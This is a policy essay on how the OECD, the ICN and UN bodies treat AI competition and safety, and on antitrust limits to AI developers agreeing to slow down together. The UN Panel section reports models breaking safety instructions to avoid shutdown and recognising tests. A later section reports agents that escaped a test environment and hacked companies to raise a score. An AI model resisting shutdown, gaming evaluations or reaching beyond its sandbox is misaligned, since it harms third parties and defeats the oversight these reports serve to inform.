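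The American delegation was more concerned, arguing that a company with its own health data could build specialised models, for example in genetics, and easily dominate that market. It also argued that a modest intervention at the right time can prevent a much larger one later. Business at OECD, which represents companies, replied that a lack of legal tools had never yet stopped authorities from acting. Greece doubted that the EU's rule against abuse of a dominant position works fast enough to be one of those tools.

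In October 2025 the OECD published *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions*, which Canada had requested for the G7 competition meeting in Ottawa. The paper compares how authorities have responded to software that sets prices. OECD staff found that the authorities share many concerns but enforce the law in different ways and to different degrees. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *What compliance steps do businesses need to consider as regulatory scrutiny rises?* that enforcement remains limited outside the United States. The best-known American case is the Department of Justice's suit against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords.

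Two more papers followed for the committee's meetings that December. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) covers the physical side of AI, mainly chips and data centres. Each level of supply often has only a few firms, and they increasingly own stakes in one another or work at several levels. The staff also shared the G7 authorities' concerns about partnerships and hiring.

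The staff also raised the less familiar concern that, as some layers of the AI stack mature and their products become interchangeable, the few remaining sellers may find it easier to collude. The paper cites the makers of DRAM, a standard type of memory chip, who fixed prices around 2000. Competition authorities in OECD countries had taken little enforcement action on AI infrastructure when the paper appeared, although some investigations were under way.

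The other December paper, the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets*, is about firms that use AI. Its main finding is that AI's effect on competition depends heavily on the circumstances. For example, if an AI system lets two accountants serve as many clients as a firm of ten, a small practice can compete with a large one, which is good for clients. But if every practice in town rents the same model, its provider can raise the price for all of them or start selling accounting services itself. Digital Watch's *OECD paper examines competition effects of AI adoption in downstream markets* lists this dependence on a few model and cloud providers among the paper's concerns, along with collusion and personalised pricing.

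Safety is a minor topic in this work. The executive summary of the infrastructure paper omits it and mentions security only as a reason governments intervene in the supply chain. The June 2026 brief on AI markets, which OECD economists wrote outside the committee, treats safety risks mainly as a barrier to AI adoption.

Speakers came closer to the subject at the 2024 hearing. Schrepel pointed out that large companies often lobby for rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. Yong Lim, a law professor in Seoul, proposed that the committee study "regulation-based market power", meaning power a firm has because of the rules it works under. Costly safety tests raise the question of whether they create such power, and answering it would take people who know the tests and people who know the market. In December 2025 the committee turned to infrastructure and downstream markets instead.

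Singapore, which takes part in the committee without belonging to the OECD, described the most practical link between safety and competition. It has developed software that companies can use to check their AI systems against principles of good practice. According to the OECD summary, Singapore's competition authority wanted to add checks for algorithmic collusion and for self-preferencing, in which a system favours its owner's products. This makes sense because a pricing program that learns to collude without instructions may be doing something its owner did not intend, so a safety tester and a competition official could run the same test on it.

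### Joint work under one roof

The June 2024 hearing was also the closest the two committees came to a joint session. Juraj Čorba, who chaired the Working Party on AI Governance, opened the discussion. He quoted recommendation 2.3 to the competition delegates, warned that rising training costs could keep firms out of the market, and suggested that partnerships such as the one between Microsoft and OpenAI need new methods of analysis. He also promised the delegates his working party's support.

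But Čorba was a guest at the hearing, which the Competition Committee ran. The two committees do not seem to have written a paper or taken on a task together.

Their staff cooperate more. In their infrastructure paper, Jackson and Hogg (2025) thank six colleagues from the directorate for science and technology, which does the OECD's AI work. Thiemann (2025), also of the Competition Division, thanks three, including two from the division for AI. Both papers belong to an OECD-wide project on AI. The OECD also published the 2024 competition paper in its series of AI papers, where officials who follow AI policy are more likely to see it.

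The OECD's Economics Department, Competition Division and science and technology directorate jointly organised an online event in April 2026. The draft agenda, *Competition in the AI landscape* (2026), has one session on the main competition issues in AI and another on how to measure them, but none on safety. A board member of the Portuguese competition authority was to speak, alongside academics and economists.

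Working in the same organisation has therefore led staff to produce joint work on the economics of AI, but very little on how safety rules and market power affect each other. Staff can't fix that alone, because delegates set a committee's programme. The problem also extends beyond AI. In a review of the Competition Committee for the Council, the OECD found strong ties with outside competition networks but "comparatively more limited" collaboration with other OECD bodies.

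### A network of enforcers

Authorities from 14 jurisdictions founded the ICN in 2001, and it now has about 140 members. It has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat, so member authorities lend it their own staff. The agenda for its May 2026 annual conference in Manila lists an official of the Italian competition authority under "ICN Secretariat" (ICN, 2026).

Five groups do most of the International Competition Network's work. They cover mergers, cartels, the conduct of dominant firms, how to run a competition agency, and advocacy, which means persuading governments to keep markets open. Officials from several authorities chair each group. The groups hold workshops and write manuals and recommended practices, which members can adopt or ignore.

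In the ICN, AI belongs mainly to a newer group for technologists, which the US Federal Trade Commission set up in 2023 and Britain's CMA has chaired since 2025. According to the ICN's *Statement of Achievements 2025/2026* (2026), the group now has four subgroups, whose programme began in March 2026. Australia, Mexico and Brazil lead the one on algorithmic collusion, and Spain, Kenya and Chile lead the one on what AI means for markets. The other two cover authorities' own tools, such as AI for their daily work and methods for searching seized computers. Most of the group's results so far concern these tools. At one meeting, members demonstrated a bot for merger decisions and an AI agent that looks for websites designed to trick customers.

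The ICN's most useful recent product for AI cases may be a checklist for designing interim measures procedures, although it doesn't single out AI. The French authority led the project. Interim measures are orders to stop a practice during an investigation. In a case as slow as the Google search one, such an order could keep a small model developer connected to its cloud provider until the final ruling.

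Members also get to know their counterparts at other authorities. When several authorities review the same merger, their officials can compare timetables and, if the companies agree, share confidential documents. But each authority still makes its own decision. In April 2023 the CMA blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and three weeks later the European Commission approved it with conditions. The CMA accepted a revised deal that October. Both authorities belong to the ICN, but the network has no power to settle such disagreements, open investigations or fine companies.

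This modesty may be why the network keeps its members through political changes, since a manual on procedure contains no accusations against any American company. The United States seems to have stayed away from the G7 meeting in Ottawa, but its Department of Justice still leads the ICN's project on fair procedure with the German and Polish authorities.

### Independence and its price

Competition authorities have a good reason to spend their time with one another. Firms have to be able to rely on the law applying to them equally, whatever their nationality, and many governments now have an AI company they want to win. For example, an authority might help write a national AI strategy that depends on the success of a domestic chip maker. If a foreign rival complained a year later that the chip maker was shutting it out, and the authority rejected the complaint, the rival's lawyers would quote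 the strategy on appeal even if the decision was sound. The rival's government might also retaliate.

The Autorité de la concurrence's *2026 National Fair Competition Conference of China*, a speech given in Xi'an on 7 September 2026, makes this case. The French authority accepts that industrial and geopolitical aims are legitimate but wants governments to pursue them with other tools. It argues that bending competition policy to serve those aims would weaken legal certainty and the confidence that markets depend on. The argument was relevant to its audience because China's competition regulator is part of the central government.

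But the same speech gives a reason for talking to policymakers. The authority wants to be a "trusted adviser" and argues that an independent opinion is useful because it is honest. An adviser has to be in touch with the people who need the advice. The speech adds, "Independence, furthermore, does not imply isolation," but the international bodies it then names (the European Competition Network, the ICN, and the OECD's Competition Committee with its Global Forum) are all places where competition officials meet each other.

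Merger control shows that a competition authority can work with officials who have other aims and keep its independence. Many countries screen foreign investment for national security risks, often while the competition authority is examining the same deal. In February 2026 the ICN held a webinar on how the two reviews fit together, including the channels officials use to cooperate. The security officials assess whether the buyer is a risk, while the competition authority assesses whether customers will have enough choice, and neither has to adopt the other's aims. A competition authority and an AI safety institute could work together in the same way.

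Without such a channel, the findings of competition officials and economists may never reach the people who write AI rules. A footnote in the June 2026 brief shows what those people could miss. Anthropic had released its Mythos models only to selected companies, for cybersecurity reasons. People who work on safety see a limited release as an obvious precaution with a model that is good at finding security holes, but the OECD economists cite the Mythos release as the latest example of how early partnerships with large firms can "confer an undue competitive advantage".

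Both views may be right. The footnote does not discuss whether the security reasons were good ones, or whether Anthropic could have chosen the companies more openly. Economists are not well placed to judge the security reasons, and a safety institute has no particular reason to think about how openly the companies were chosen. The brief advises competition authorities to coordinate with other regulators at home, such as energy and digital regulators, but does not mention the safety institutes.

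## The United Nations: one dialogue on AI, another body for competition

The UN also assigns AI and competition to separate bodies, but unlike the OECD, it lets every country send delegates to both. Its scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on AI governance originated in the same text, which covers both safety and market power.

### The Global Digital Compact

In September 2024, governments adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* without a vote, as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Compact covers digital technology in general, except for its military uses. In its opening passages, governments recognised that new technologies bring risks to humanity, "some of which are not yet fully known", and that people must keep oversight of these technologies.

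One of the Compact's principles is that fair inclusion in the digital economy requires "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". This is firmer than the Paris phrase five months later about "avoiding" market concentration, because it clearly covers concentration that already exists. The principle also bears on why Bletchley left competition out. If the United States and China could both accept a sentence about market power in 2024, they could agree on the subject, at least when the sentence named no industry and required no action.

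Critics noticed the lack of action while governments were still negotiating. *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook*, an article on the digital justice website Bot Populi, welcomed the principle but found no commitments to match it. *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), from the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, similarly complained that the first draft's section on access to technology did not mention combating market dominance.

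Governments used the Compact to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. But they had placed its principle on market power under the digital economy, so the principle did not automatically become part of either body's work.

### The subjects of the Panel and the Dialogue

The General Assembly settled the details a year later, in a resolution of 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", and may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Panel publishes one report a year, and shorter briefs on particular themes when it sees fit.

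The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly gave it seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- whether different countries' approaches to governing AI can work together
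- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

Safety is first on the resolution's list, but the resolution doesn't mention competition or market concentration. A delegate could raise them under economic implications, or argue that open models help new firms enter the market, but nobody has to prepare for that discussion or report on it afterwards.

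The Dialogue has no power to make rules and lasts at most two days a year. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. These will inform a review of the Compact, at which the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

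### What the Panel found

The Panel has 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity. Its co-chairs are the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. They released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue. A comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026).

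The Panel's main finding on safety is that safeguards are falling behind what AI systems can do. Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory settings some have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Testing is also becoming less informative. A model may refuse all of a regulator's hundred requests to write malicious software, but if it recognised the test, the regulator still doesn't know whether it would refuse a customer.

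Outsiders also depend on the developers for evidence about safety. Developers design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel concludes that safety assurance depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

The Panel's preliminary report is more specific about market concentration than any summit text. It lists three steps in the supply of advanced AI at which one company has 80% or more of the world market: the Dutch firm ASML in the machines that print the finest chips, TSMC in making those chips, and Nvidia in designing AI chips. The three largest firms together hold over 60% of the market at each of three other steps: fast memory, cloud computing, and AI models that other companies use online.

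The market shares come from the OECD's 2025 competition paper on AI infrastructure. The UN's AI experts have therefore used competition specialists' work, though only as a reference.

The Panel measures concentration by country separately. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China has 15%, and the rest of the world has 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35, and everyone else 13.

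The Panel gives several reasons to worry about a concentrated market. Dominant firms can charge high prices, which even companies outside the AI industry end up paying. They may gain too much influence over their regulators. A supplier, or its government, can also pressure a country by threatening to withdraw computing power. Something similar had happened three weeks earlier, when an American order led Anthropic to shut off two of its models worldwide.

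Safety and competition are related because the private firms that build nearly all the leading models also make many of the decisions about safeguards, who may use a model, and when a capability is too dangerous to release. If three companies supply most of the models that other businesses use, their three internal policies determine how well most of those businesses' customers are protected. A mistake in one policy then affects a great many people, and customers who dislike that policy have two other suppliers to choose from.

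In its chapter on security, however, the Panel blames "pure competition between corporations and countries" for a race to the bottom, and thinks shared standards could prevent it. Market concentration and such a race can occur together, since three firms can dominate a market and still rush to beat one another. But adding suppliers could reduce concentration and make the race worse. The Panel describes both problems without comparing them.

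The Panel comes closest to addressing competition in a list of questions for further study, where it asks how liability, copyright, competition and safety frameworks can adapt to models that change every week. Its planned briefs cover other topics, including the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and financial markets. More briefs could be added, and the Panel is willing to take on tasks that member states set.

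A brief on how safety rules affect market entry would suit the Panel well. The Panel could estimate how many small developers would stop selling models if each had to pay for an outside evaluation, because that is a factual question and answering it doesn't require telling any government what to do.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. One count may include people who registered but didn't attend.

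The meeting was large for a two-day event. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes, the speeches alone would have taken more than eight hours.

The organisers sorted the Assembly's subjects into four themes, which Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists in part: AI's implications for economies and societies, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Safety therefore had its own session, and the recording that accompanies the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* runs for almost three hours. Competition issues such as Nvidia's market share would probably have belonged in the first session, alongside ethics, culture and language.

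Campaigners wanted firmer results on safety and asked the co-chairs to include a set of prohibitions in the summary, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The prohibitions covered mass surveillance using biometric data, AI that manipulates people by design, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, emphasised money for existing commitments and ways to measure progress.

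The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas where views were converging. The UN's office for digital technologies sets them out in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

1. AI is promising for development, provided governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
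3. Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

None of the four areas of convergence is about competition between firms, and they cover safety only as risks to be weighed and as harm to children. The co-chairs did not include loss of control, although the Panel had presented its findings on the subject at the same meeting. A subject's absence from the list does not mean that delegates ignored it, since they may have discussed it and disagreed.

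The meaning of "concentration" seems to have changed between the Panel and the Dialogue. According to the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, Secretary-General António Guterres named the concentration of AI power as one of the Panel's key points. In the Dialogue's second area of convergence, the corresponding problem is a gap between countries. Indian officials made the same shift from concentration to a gap between countries before the New Delhi summit.

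Tech Policy Press' *UN scientific panel warns of AI concentration but UN's vision entrenches it* argues that a tension between warning of concentration and entrenching it runs through the UN's work on AI. The Panel's comments on wider access give this view some support. The Panel expects better access to computing power to make poorer countries less dependent, and notes that it would also open "new markets for suppliers". Those suppliers are mostly the companies whose market shares the Panel lists on the previous page of its report.

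The co-chairs' emphasis on capacity is still better than an emphasis on access alone, and it may also help competition. Suppose a health ministry keeps its records on one company's cloud, and the company raises the price by 40%. If the ministry employs engineers who can move the records to another provider, it can credibly threaten to leave, whereas a ministry that has only been given cheap computing time has to pay the higher price.

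The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Geneva summit. Its co-chairs are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, who were appointed on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They choose the topics and lead the consultations on priorities, so they could add competition as a topic without a new resolution. Governments would have to agree before competition could become one of the common understandings.

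### UNCTAD and the competition experts

The UN's forum for competition is much older than its forum for AI. In 1980 the General Assembly adopted a set of principles on business practices that restrict competition, usually called the UN Set. The Set, which UNCTAD oversees, covers cartels and the abuse of a dominant position. It is a recommendation, so it does not bind governments.

Competition officials from UNCTAD's member states meet once a year in Geneva, usually in July, as the Intergovernmental Group of Experts on Competition Law and Policy. They compare laws, review one another's competition systems and arrange help for newer authorities. Every five years, a larger conference reviews the Set and the UN's guidelines on consumer protection.

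The Set forbids the group to act like a tribunal or to pass judgement on particular governments or companies in connection with a specific transaction. Suppose Zambia's competition authority suspects that a cloud provider charges Zambian banks twice what it charges South African ones for the same service. The experts could not declare the price unlawful, but they could explain how other authorities have handled price discrimination, and UNCTAD could train the officials who investigate.

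That help is more useful to a competition authority in Lusaka than to one in Brussels. Many of UNCTAD's members have a young authority with a small budget, or no authority at all. Most members of the OECD's Competition Committee are rich countries, and the G7 authorities have staff who can analyse a model licence or a cloud contract themselves.

UNCTAD also published figures on concentration in AI in its 2025 technology report. It estimated that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, funded about 40% of the world's business research and development, and that the United States accounted for about 70% of private investment in AI in 2023.

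Both figures are better evidence of who can afford to develop new technology than of who controls a particular market, so neither measures market concentration as a competition authority would. The 100 companies include drug and car makers, which don't compete with Nvidia, and the 40% covers research of every kind. The investment figure is for a country, where hundreds of firms may be competing for the money.

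The most recent review conference took place in Geneva in the second week of July 2025, the same week as the AI for Good summit, the UN's largest regular event on AI. The two meetings had different organisers and mostly different delegates. Six weeks later, the General Assembly adopted its resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue.

The resolution does not mention UNCTAD or create any formal link between UNCTAD's competition work and the Dialogue. The closest provision is paragraph 9, in which the Assembly encourages UN bodies to take account of what the Panel and the Dialogue produce, within their existing mandates and to build capacity. The paragraph covers information passing from the AI forums to other UN bodies. It gives UNCTAD's competition experts no place on the Dialogue's agenda and includes no request for the Panel to consult them.

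UNCTAD's research reaches the Panel informally. The Panel used UNCTAD's 2025 technology report for its statement that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no part in major AI governance discussions. It relied on the OECD instead for shares of the AI market.

The Assembly also decided to hold the Dialogue alongside AI for Good in 2026 and a forum on science and technology in New York in 2027. If the Dialogue continues, it will return to Geneva in 2028, and the Assembly could schedule it for the week when UNCTAD's competition experts meet there. One joint afternoon would let officials from small competition authorities hear what safety testing involves, and let AI negotiators hear who might be unable to pay for it. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, told reporters in July 2026 that the aim was "not to build another silo", which is a good argument for a joint session.

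### The BRICS statement and China's proposed organisation

Other groups of states want the UN to have a larger role in AI. In a leaders' statement issued in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. They also treated market regulation as part of AI governance, along with data and access to technology, which the General Assembly did not do in its resolution the following month. On safety, they wrote in fairly general terms about reducing risks.

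The BRICS text has the same standing as a summit declaration. One government may use "market regulation" to stop a dominant firm from shutting out rivals, while another may use it to protect a national champion from foreign firms. The leaders could agree on the wording without choosing between these aims.

Three weeks later, at an AI conference in Shanghai, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and called for a balance between development and security. The same day, China published an action plan that included work on assessing AI risks. President Xi Jinping promoted the organisation at an Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025, when it was still a proposal, with Shanghai as the intended headquarters.

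Chinese officials often complain of technological monopoly, but their main target is American export controls. These controls do reduce choice, since a laboratory in Shanghai has one fewer supplier if Washington forbids Nvidia to sell its best chips in China. But Nvidia would be glad to sell them, and no competition authority can order a foreign government to change its export law. An organisation that fought monopoly in this sense might do nothing about a company that overcharges its customers.

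China also applies ordinary competition law to Nvidia. In September 2025 its market regulator announced a preliminary finding that the company had broken antimonopoly law in connection with an earlier takeover. The announcement came while Chinese and American officials were holding trade talks in Madrid. The finding may have been sound, but the timing made it easy for Americans to read it as a bargaining move. A competition forum in which either power had a leading role would face the same suspicion. Brookings (2026) titled its briefing on that year's meetings *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

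### The American objection and the reply

The United States did not oppose the resolution of August 2025, which the Assembly adopted by consensus, but its position soon hardened. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the Panel's 40 members. An opinion article in the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times, written during the Geneva meeting, describes the administration as preferring trusted partnerships and market-led innovation.

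The Dialogue cannot adopt rules, and the Panel cannot even recommend them, but it is reasonable to worry about what the two might become after the review of the Compact. Most UN members have no company that builds frontier models, so they could vote for costly rules and bear little of the cost. Some governments would also like "trustworthy" AI to mean AI that does not criticise them.

The UN's supporters reply that no other forum includes everyone. Guterres described the Dialogue as giving "every country a seat at the table". *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory group, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none.

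That count is now out of date. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 belonged to none of the seven initiatives and 75 belonged to at least one. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration in 2026, so at least 15 or so of the 118 must have been among them. But a summit's host can still decide which countries to invite, whereas UN members keep their seats regardless of who presides.

A country's participation matters in different ways for safety and for competition. On safety, one powerful government can undo much of what the others agree by staying out. If 192 countries accepted a common test for dangerous capabilities and the United States refused, the test would miss many of the models it was meant for. The other countries could require the test before those models were sold in their own markets, but they could not inspect a model that a laboratory in San Francisco had not yet released.

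Competition law depends less on the United States. Without American consent, Kenya's competition authority can investigate a foreign cloud provider for how it treats customers in Kenya and fine it if it has broken the law. The authority may still need advice on how to define the market, and it may fear retaliation. UNCTAD's experts can help with market definition. The risk of retaliation is easier to bear if several authorities in a region open similar cases at about the same time, which they are more likely to do if their officials already know one another.

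## When AI developers cooperate on safety: the conflict with competition law

Governments could leave AI safety and competition to different officials as long as few decisions involved both. In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted rival developers to slow down together for the sake of safety. Deciding whether to allow this involves both, because competition authorities exist partly to stop rivals from agreeing to supply less.

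### The proposals to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build their own successors. As Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the company expected to slow or pause its most advanced work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added this condition because a pause by one developer alone would mostly change which developer leads.

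On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a closed test environment. They had hacked at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models.

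A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that senior executives were among the signatories. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories wanted Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that a slowdown would require, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In a supportive statement, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work that the American government would lead.

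Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the legal problems, sets out his three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
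3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

A company can let outside evaluators in on its own, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to do so. The legal problem arises when developers agree with each other on limits. They might decide, for example, that a model able to break into software at a certain rate must pass more tests before anyone develops it further, or cap the computing power used in training. Amodei conceded that some of this was "legally challenging" and mentioned waivers of antitrust restrictions in a footnote.

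Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed Anthropic's CEO the same day he called for the AI industry to slow down. Musk doubted that research would slow, but thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the call because he thought developers already had a strong incentive to fix their models, since customers won't buy a dangerous product.

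President Trump also said no, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

By the end of November Anthropic had also tried slowing down alone. It postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and barred newly trained frontier models for 14 days from helping to develop later ones, except in safety work. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google had released four new models since mid-October. Anthropic's delay raises no antitrust question, since it involved no agreement, but it did nothing to slow Google.

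### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are so rarely harmless that courts condemn them without hearing the justification. Lawyers call these illegal per se. A developer accused of a per se violation could not call a safety researcher to explain why the limit was wise, because the explanation would be irrelevant.

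Safety has been a poor defence even when the Supreme Court was willing to consider it. In 1978, the Court heard the case of an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and that a judge could not reopen the question for one profession.

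A 1984 case about televised college football leaves slightly more room for cooperation. The Court repeated that limits on output are normally illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because teams can't play a league season unless they agree on some rules. It still struck down the limits. AI developers would have to argue that they, too, can supply safe AI only by working together, which is awkward when each already sells a model it describes as safe.

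European law has a more obvious place for the argument. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU first prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and its examples include limiting "production, markets, technical development, or investment". A coordinated slowdown could involve all four. The article then permits an agreement that meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
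2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Each restriction is indispensable to achieving that benefit.
4. The firms do not gain the power to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The firms must prove that they meet all four conditions. Since 2004 they have had to judge this for themselves, and an authority or a court can later disagree.

### Three developers and three agreements

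Three leading developers, A, B and C, agree to share incident reports, apply a common safety test, and delay their new models by six months.

Incident reports are the easiest kind of safety cooperation to defend. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that OpenAI's escaped agents communicated through a software repository that their test environments shared. If this had happened at developer A, developers B and C would want to know so that they could check their own environments, and no customer would lose anything. The report becomes a competition problem if it also reveals commercial plans. If A adds that the model was due in March and won't be ready until June, B knows it can keep its old prices until summer.

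The developers can avoid this by using a standard form that leaves out prices, costs, customers and release dates, and an independent body that passes on only the technical part. American agencies accepted a similar arrangement in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats that statement as a useful model. In 2015 Congress passed a law that exempts the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law but does not permit rivals to exchange their competitive plans. Congress has extended the law only to 11 December 2026, and business groups want the annual defence bill to renew it until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

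Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a comparable exemption for AI. It would let developers exchange information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a Bloomberg report that the proposal is now part of the same defence bill, which Congress had not finished by the start of December.

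A common safety test needs more care. US courts usually judge technical standards under the rule of reason, because customers gain when they can compare products. A test carries the least legal risk if any developer can help write it, its method is public and each firm decides what to do with its own result. EU guidelines on standards set similar conditions.

The main risk is that the companies that write the test use it against competitors. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a fire safety association was about to approve plastic conduit in its electrical code. They recruited about 230 people to join and vote against it, and the plastic stayed out of the code. The Supreme Court upheld the antitrust verdict against one of the steel conduit makers in 1988. A, B and C could do something similar less visibly, with a test that takes a month on hardware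 only they own. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitor's model can pass. Having a safety institute write the test would reduce this risk, though the institute would still need advice from people who build models.

Developers also take on more legal risk if they promise to act together on the test's results. Felstead describes a scheme by two researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides voluntarily, there is little legal risk. If they sign a common agreement, a court could treat it as a plain limit on output. In an intermediate version, each developer has a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells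 them when to stop. A and B then have no contract with each other, but B still has to keep its product off the market when A's model fails the test.

The six-month delay carries the greatest risk because its whole purpose is to limit output. If the new models would do the same work as the old ones for half the price, a law firm that spends $40,000 a month on AI would save $20,000 a month by switching, so the delay would cost it $120,000. Meanwhile, A, B and C keep selling the old models without having to worry that one of the others will release something better. The loss to customers is certain, but the gain in safety depends on whether the developers spend the six months on alignment research or on something else, such as advertising.

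The delay would also resemble a cartel in how it operates. To make it last, the developers would have to commit themselves, notify each other, check that nobody is cheating and punish anyone who does. Felstead observes that these features prove the existence and terms of an illegal agreement. Private plaintiffs in the United States can recover three times their loss, so if customers lost $500 million, the developers could owe $1.5 billion.

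In Europe the developers could try to meet the four conditions. They might show that safer models are a form of progress, and that their customers are among the people a catastrophe would hurt. Indispensability is harder to prove, since A may need two months to fix its model and C may need none. The condition on eliminating competition is the most difficult, because a delay protects the public best when no fourth developer carries on, but the closer A, B and C come to being the whole market, the less competition is left.

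Two European cases suggest which agreements between AI developers competition law might allow. In 1999 the European Commission let makers of washing machines agree to stop selling their least efficient models, which saved buyers money on electricity and reduced pollution. The makers still competed with one another on their other models. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* puts the fines at about a billion dollars. The Commission did not object to the carmakers' common standard for the filler neck of the tank that held the cleaning fluid.

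An agreement not to release models with one specified dangerous ability is more like the washing machine case than an agreement to delay every new model would be. If rivals agreed to adopt Musk's idea of holding capabilities back from the public, the agreement would be hard to defend, because customers would get nothing new while the companies kept building stronger models for themselves.

### Does competition law block needed cooperation?

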